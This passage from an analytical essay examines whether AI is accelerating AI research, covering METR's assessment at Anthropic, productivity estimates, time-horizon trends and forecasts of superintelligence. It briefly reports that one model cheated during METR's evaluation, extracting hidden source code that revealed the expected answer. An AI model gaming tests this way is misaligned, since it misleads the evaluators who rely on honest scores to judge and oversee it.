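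AI could therefore get much better at AI research without improving nearly as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow abilities, so training methods could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere rose slowly for lack of data. The range of narrow abilities could still be large, since software can check many tasks in programming and mathematics as well as in AI research.

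Better methods may also make data go further. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has done this, in which case data might never become a bottleneck. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, the compute problem gets worse, because the small experiments of Lourie and colleagues don't work for research on data. Automated researchers might have to test some of the most valuable improvements on large models.

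Of the four bottlenecks, a shortage of data seems least likely to stop AI from getting better at the parts of AI research that software can check, but it could easily limit what else the resulting systems can do. The best test would be to train a model only on tasks that software can check, then have experts judge its work on tasks that it can't. If the model improved as quickly on the second set as on the first, that would suggest that a shortage of human examples doesn't matter much.

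### Research judgement

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to choose a good problem, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. If AI lacked it, and people's share of the work stayed the same, research output in Tadepalli's model would have a ceiling even with unlimited compute.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured two of these abilities, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, including training language models and choosing data for them. The tested model described each experiment in words and a separate coding agent carried it out, so the results didn't depend on the tested model's programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

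Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The model refused one task, but comparing it with the experts on the other seven gives almost the same result.

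Better judgement can partly replace compute, because halving the hours of experiments a researcher needs saves as much time as doubling the speed of the chip. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $280, including the chip, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's.

The newest models have improved more at reaching good answers quickly than at finding better ones. Their efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

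The best models also rarely checked whether a gain was real. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This could become a serious weakness in a long project, where each decision depends on earlier results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature, and most tuned or combined known methods. But the experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so the tasks may not have required any.

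The tasks were easier than frontier research in other ways. They needed only one chip, researchers could quickly find out how well a solution worked, and nobody had to decide which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant.

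Current models fail at some research tasks that don't require originality. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 can't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Finding out why a large system went wrong may require a different kind of judgement from improving a score on a small task. People might have to keep doing this work even if AI designed most of the experiments.

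Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to the model of Cunningham and colleagues to see how better judgement could affect self-improvement. If AI did all the research, the self-improvement loop would sustain itself for most plausible values of the benefit from better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only for the higher values, and not at all once experiments accounted for more than about 30% of spending. This calculation assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as on the eight small tasks, which nobody has tested.

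Testing how well models choose research problems would take longer. A company could have models and senior researchers propose projects, give the same resources to randomly chosen proposals from each group, and have judges compare the results a year later without knowing who proposed what. This would be expensive, but it would measure the part of judgement that TasteVal leaves out.

### Automating hardware research as well

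These bottlenecks would restrict progress most if the number of chips stayed fixed, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Progress that depends on compute could therefore continue, though the supply of chips would help set its pace.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study what happens if AI also speeds up research in other sectors. Their model has two kinds of feedback. Discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth accelerates if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

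One simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, assumes that AI automates all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. The model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. The same study also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. A single hard task therefore doesn't have to stop the process, because the share of work that people do can shrink faster than the bottleneck tightens.

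But the result depends on what counts as "fast enough", which is hard to say without good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. TasteVal suggests that one part of judgement is quickly becoming automatable, while AI's ability to choose problems remains largely unmeasured. Relying on new chips to relieve a compute shortage would also slow the loop, and Ord's theorem rules out a mathematical singularity if each pass through the loop takes at least some minimum time.

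## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

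### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw test scores, training compute, staff numbers and figures on how much employees used AI, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

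The test scores included those of models that Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to those models. The unreleased models matter because a company's researchers may use a model long before the public does. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models' scores make that argument hard to defend.

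METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests on one scale. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
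| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made nearly two years' progress in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may do less than other companies to tune its models for tests, in which case the models' scores are a poor guide to its progress.

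All these figures come from well-specified tasks, which software or another model can score. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's models do so well on many of the tests that further gains are getting harder to measure.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the figure refers to 80% of the increase in pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

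Companies also use compute for experiments, not just for training. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

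Suppose that AI doubled the amount of research labour and the company doubled its research compute to match, making progress twice as fast. The extra labour alone would have made progress 46% faster, and the extra compute alone would have made it 37% faster. AI's contribution is therefore 46% of the gain if we count what its labour would add alone, or 63% if we count what the company would lose without it. The 46% figure is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, which has to happen on a fixed stock of chips.

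### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. It said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If that is right, shortages of chips, time and data are not yet holding Anthropic back as much as sceptics would expect. The missing details about bottlenecks are especially unfortunate because outsiders cannot check this finding without them.

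METR's account is quite credible because it disclosed the weak points of its own position. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

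Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Brinsa reports that the company's public risk report in August described a significant but less than twofold speedup from AI. A private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

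*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI can't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

### What the companies count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, but that share doesn't measure how much code there was or whether it was useful. Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

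Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is more relevant than a count of lines of code, but it still doesn't measure speed. If Claude led a quarter of the projects and each took as long as before, research would go faster only if the people it replaced did other useful work.

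OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

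A success rate doesn't translate directly into time saved. Suppose that Hanne, the engineer at a frontier company, has a task that would take her three hours. She spends 20 minutes describing it to an agent and checking the result, and if the agent fails she does the whole task herself:

| Agent's success rate | Hanne's average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (all tasks, March) | 2 hours 39 minutes | 1.1 times |
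| 46% (all tasks, October) | 1 hour 57 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 58 minutes | 3.1 times |
| 25% (writing inference code) | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1.2 times |

Real agents do somewhat better than this, because a failed attempt can contain useful work and Hanne can correct an agent halfway through. They could also do worse if she misses an error and finds it a week later.

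OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. But it notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

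### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Suppose Hanne's research project takes ten days. She spends five writing code, three waiting for a training run, and two working out what the results mean and what to try next. If an agent lets her write the code eight times as fast, the coding takes about 0.6 days, and the other five days don't change. The project now takes 5.6 days, so it goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

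Hanne could start a second project while she waits, but both projects would need chips. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort over time and become the important bottlenecks. Some of those tasks may not stay hard to automate, since TasteVal found that the best model was already more efficient than experts at designing small experiments.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the same eightfold figure to argue that the gain is still substantial. If coding and other work were always needed in fixed proportions, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double the number of projects they finished, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, either the extra code replaces some of the work people used to do in other ways, or a lot of it is worth very little.

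In the simplest version of Kwa's model, research output per person is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, because coding took about half of researchers' time. Eight times the code therefore gives 2.8 times the output. If AI mostly speeds up code that matters little, Kwa gets 2.3 to 2.7 times the output.

The estimate is lower again if AI uses more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. With a central value of 1.8, the eightfold increase becomes about 4.4-fold, and output per researcher rises by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.1. Some code would not have been written without AI and was probably unnecessary. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

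Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree with the modelling. Research also needs compute, so overall progress speeds up by less. By Greenblatt's formula, 2.5 times the labour on the same chips makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's assessment implies a similar contribution from AI, but this agreement is weak confirmation because the two estimates use different baseline periods and the formula is a rough guess.

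### What developers believe and what trials measure

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than modelling it, but their answers can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks on which they could use it took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

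This result applies to tools from early 2025, though people still cite it as evidence that AI coding tools don't work. METR (2026) reported in February on a later trial with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

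The later trial probably understates the benefit, because developers who gained a lot from AI were less willing to risk having to work without it. If AI halved the time needed for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, and developers kept the first kind of task out of the trial, it would find that AI had no effect. METR therefore concluded that tools from late 2025 had probably sped developers up, but that it couldn't say by how much. According to Kwa, by mid-2026 developers preferred using AI so strongly that a trial of this kind was no longer possible.

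The remaining evidence comes from surveys, despite their weaknesses. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was a 3-fold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the question. The gap would make sense if people use AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing before. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3-fold as of March 2025 and 2-fold as of March 2026.

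The first of those figures covers part of the period when METR measured a slowdown, which is a reason to discount both figures. The increase from one to the other may be more reliable than either figure alone, if people exaggerate by about the same amount each year.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have had further problems. METR (2026) reviewed one that the company had used as evidence that its models couldn't automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how the company framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the company's conclusion about risk, but based on other evidence.

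### The trend in time horizons

METR's time horizons measure what AI agents can do, so they don't rely on anyone's opinion. METR used to estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. After METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The trend depends quite a lot on the starting date, and including 2023 lowers growth to about sevenfold a year, or a doubling every 131 days, which is the figure Tadepalli used in his model.

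Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of at least 12 hours, but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about one hour. A researcher who needs dependable results would notice much less progress than the 12-hour figure suggests.

The test also measures mostly coding, a skill companies have worked especially hard to improve. METR has had few tasks long enough for the newest models, so the curve is least certain in its most recent part, which would show whether growth is still speeding up.

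More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. If a company starts releasing a model every two months instead of every six, its progress may seem to have accelerated when each model is only a smaller step. When Epoch AI analyzed whether capabilities had accelerated, one of its four ways of handling the data connected successive record-setting models with a line, so that more frequent releases wouldn't by themselves count as faster progress.

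### A single speedup or a growing one

Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some index until new AI tools double the pace. If that is the only speedup, the models gain 20 points in each of the next three years. If better models also make research faster each year, the gains might be 20, 30 and 45 points. The two cases look the same after one year.

METR's data on Anthropic cover about one year of the faster pace. They are fairly good evidence that progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, and weaker evidence that AI caused most of the change. But comparing the average pace before and after October 2025 can't show whether the pace is still increasing. One hint that it may be is Mowshowitz's report that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

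The pace of AI progress has also changed before for other reasons. Time horizons began to grow much faster in 2024, when AI was contributing little to research, and a year later METR's trial still found that AI slowed developers down. *METR Time Horizons* connects the faster growth with reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which software checks a model's attempts. Companies were increasing their spending on it very quickly. Growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of all training. A new training method can therefore speed up progress for a couple of years without any help from AI in doing the research.

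Totals across companies can also mislead when the companies grow at different rates. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic at about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, without either company needing to speed up.

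Another year of scores from Anthropic would help a great deal in showing whether the speedup is growing. If its models improve about as much between October 2026 and October 2027 as in the year before, the speedup was probably a single step. If they improve twice as much, it is probably growing, though a loop that depends on buying more chips each year could still be too weak to sustain itself. Quarterly comparisons would give an answer sooner but would be very noisy, since even a full year of data leaves an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

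## Forecasts of when it would happen, and whose judgement they rest on

METR published its estimate for Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and within a week several forecasters had brought their dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think AI will probably take over AI research in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that the singularity will come in 2045.

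These dates differ partly because they are for different events. Much of the remaining difference comes from the forecasting method. Forecasters fit a curve that reaches infinity, extrapolate benchmark results, simulate automated research or ask experts, and in each case one assumption largely determines the date.

### Fitting a curve that reaches infinity

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking essay from early 2026, uses this curve:

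x(t) = k / (T − t) + c

Here x is some measure of AI progress, t is time, and k and c are constants. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and x goes to infinity, so T is the date of the singularity.

The essay fits the curve to five measures, including test scores, the cost of running models and the share of code that AI writes. A straight line fits four of them better. Only the fifth, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, gives a date, which is a Tuesday in 2034. That date depends on how excited researchers are rather than on what the machines can do. When a reader found three wrong test scores, the author corrected them and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

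The assumed shape of the curve matters here. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted time horizons much better than one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing and tiny differences in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

### Extending a benchmark

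Many forecasts start from time horizons. METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, which is 3.4 doublings away. If we count from March 2026, the date depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Time per doubling | AI completes half of month-long tasks | AI completes 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 | end of 2027 |
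| 4 months | spring 2027 | summer 2028 |
| 7 months | early 2028 | spring 2030 |

The seven-month doubling time is the average since 2019. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives three to four months for the period since 2024. The last column assumes that the horizon at 80% success is a twelfth of the horizon at 50%, roughly as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. With a four-month doubling time, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds more than a year to the forecast.

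All these dates assume that the trend continues, which matters more than its starting point. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested what happens if it isn't. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would shift the dates by about five months.

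The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range around 2024, so that year's fast growth is a poor guide to the future. But horizons kept growing quickly beyond that range, from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

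The newest models are also harder to score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how evaluators counted attempts in which the model cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

### Why month-long tasks would not mean an explosion

If the horizon reaches 167 hours in spring 2027, the AI would still fail half of the month-long tasks in METR's collection. Those tasks are also easier than they sound, because METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Hanne, the engineer at a frontier company, knows her own training code and might finish the same job in much less than a month.

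METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can score. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people, rather than software, judged the whole result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own capabilities index.

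Even an AI that reliably did a month of real research would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. People might still have to choose the projects, and each improvement would still have to help enough to produce the next one on the available chips. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated after that. This would be a very large change without being an intelligence explosion.

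### The model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, explains that 2027 was only Kokotajlo's most likely single year. His median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, had already moved to 2028, and other members had later medians. Many readers took the scenario as the group's central forecast, but the post suggests reading it as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

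The group has since built a simulation called the AI Futures Model. It works roughly like this:

1. It projects effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. It sets the amount of effective compute needed for an automated coder. A company has one when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
3. As AI takes over more of the research, effective compute grows faster.
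4. The simulation continues to a superhuman AI researcher. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

The second step has been the weakest. The model originally used time horizons for this step, so someone had to decide how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that judgement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

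Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite horizon is. They now prefer to extrapolate the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers. This method relies on reports about productivity instead of a guess about horizons, and developers have misjudged their own speed before.

The third step depends on how much extra research AI labour can do with limited chips. *AI 2027* bases its one-year rise to superintelligence partly on a survey that asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra compute.

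Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* answers the objection about compute with a calculation. About half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast and compute stopped growing, overall progress would still be five times as fast as before. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that algorithms can improve ten times as fast without more chips for experiments, which sceptics doubt.

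### How its forecasts have changed and fared

The group's dates have moved in both directions:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| Start of 2026 | His median for an automated coder is late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028, and Lifland's has moved by a similar amount |
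| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

In February the group graded its own predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

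Time horizons on METR's tasks grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but only two-thirds as fast as on the graph the group had published, which contained an error. The scenario looks less accurate on real work. Naam finds that it implied horizons at 80% success more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies.

Then METR's report surprised the group in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues work out from it that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the speedup from AI about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance. They went on to estimate the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

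| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point of AI ability | July to December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

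The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be unusual, or METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

The February date is the least convincing. It comes from simulations that the model had given a very low probability. When a new figure is this unlikely under a model, the model's structure may be wrong, and the few runs that match the figure may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speedup in May, the date moved later.

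Other forecasters read the same report differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She reasons that growth in compute hasn't sped up, so for the pace of overall progress to have doubled, software progress must have become two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, that speedup requires four to nine times as much labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff report informally.

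Kwa, Cotra's colleague at METR, estimated the gain in researchers' productivity at only about 2.5 times. Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted report, and her figure depends on squaring an uncertain estimate of software progress, so a small error in that estimate becomes a large one in her estimate of labour. Davidson is still unsure whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation.

### Dates from individual judgement

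Some of the best-known dates are one person's overall judgement. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, gives a 60% chance that AI will build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. In *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), the text of a lecture at Oxford, he names December 2028 as the date for systems that can do this.

Clark bases his forecast on the steady rise in test scores, the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are investing in computing facilities, and what he has seen at work. When he returned from paternity leave in February 2026, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing agents instead. He assumes that AI will progress from doing research tasks to running the whole research process. Spending more on chips may not give AI the judgement that people still supply in that process.

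Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) makes a more detailed case for superintelligence by 2030. He agrees with sceptics that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. But a program can check many of the results in AI research, so he expects AI to become very good at it while remaining poor at most other work. Automated researchers would then make as much progress in a year as the field made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the systems they built would be good at nearly everything.

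One reader objected that Patel couldn't have a real job that involved using AI every day, because anyone who did would see how limited it was. Patel replied that he had been writing about those limits for a year and a half. His forecast depends only on AI research, so AI's failures at other work don't refute it. That answer is fair as long as AI research is easier to automate than video editing.

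Another critic, Cindy Wu, doubted this. She argued that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat on, and that this requires data. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements made for one task also tend to help with others. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at producing images.

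Patel cited a study he had funded, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

These replies work well for pretraining, where progress is easy to measure, but less well for deciding what to measure next. METR staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful, and designing evaluations is very close to the work Wu described. Automated researchers may also need large experiments to find out which data help.

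In 1993, Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030, which has four years left. Because the range spans 25 years, a singularity in 2029 would be only modest evidence of his foresight. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His first date now looks reasonable and may even be late. But he put 16 years between the two events, whereas at the start of 2026 Kokotajlo expected about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland about two. If Kurzweil is right about both dates, there will be no sudden intelligence explosion after AI reaches the human level.

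Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying on a podcast in July: "We are now, like, in the singularity". Nobody can test this claim without a definition of "singularity". If it means that people can no longer predict technological change, the claim fits badly with OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

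### Whether closeness to AI improves judgement

Clark and Altman can see models that the public can't, but they also run companies that profit from high expectations. Field and colleagues give some evidence on how much a researcher's workplace matters. Of the 182 researchers they invited, 25 agreed to interviews, which took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

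The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. University researchers more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. The groups overlapped, though, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 mentioned technical limits that made them doubt explosive growth.

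The sample can't be used to infer what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on self-improvement and ten through personal contacts, which made people who take the subject seriously more likely to be included. It is therefore unsurprising that 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI. The answers used to compare groups were sorted by Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. The interviews also took place before the 2026 models came out.

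There is good evidence that insiders learn some things first. In August 2026, Anthropic privately estimated that AI was making its progress almost twice as fast. That month, the AI Futures Project's model, which relied on public evidence, gave a very low probability to even a 1.7-fold speedup by November. METR's later estimate was close to Anthropic's. A researcher who had left a frontier company told Field and colleagues that people inside had seen one confident objection after another turn out to be false.

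Seeing new models early gives insiders a lead of several months on what AI can do now. But nobody has seen what happens after full automation, and early access gives insiders much less insight into whether good ideas will become too hard to find, or whether a shortage of chips will matter once AI does most of the work. Insiders can misjudge even the present, like the developers who felt faster with AI when it was slowing them down.

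Agreement within a company is also weaker evidence than it seems. Participants said that strong believers tend to leave universities for frontier companies, so some employees held their views before they saw any internal evidence. Their colleagues mostly agree with them, and managers encourage them to discuss AI self-improvement. People who saw the evidence and then left would be the best comparison. The four former company employees had mixed views about how clear the path was, but four people are too few to support a conclusion, and some may still own shares.

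Money is another reason for caution. A startup founder in the study pointed out that frontier companies have to keep raising billions of dollars, which depends on what investors expect. Yet Clark also told his audience that a coordinated global slowdown would probably be a good thing, which is hard to explain as promotion. Academics face pressures too. One PhD student said that anyone at a university who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being ridiculed as a crackpot, and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding.

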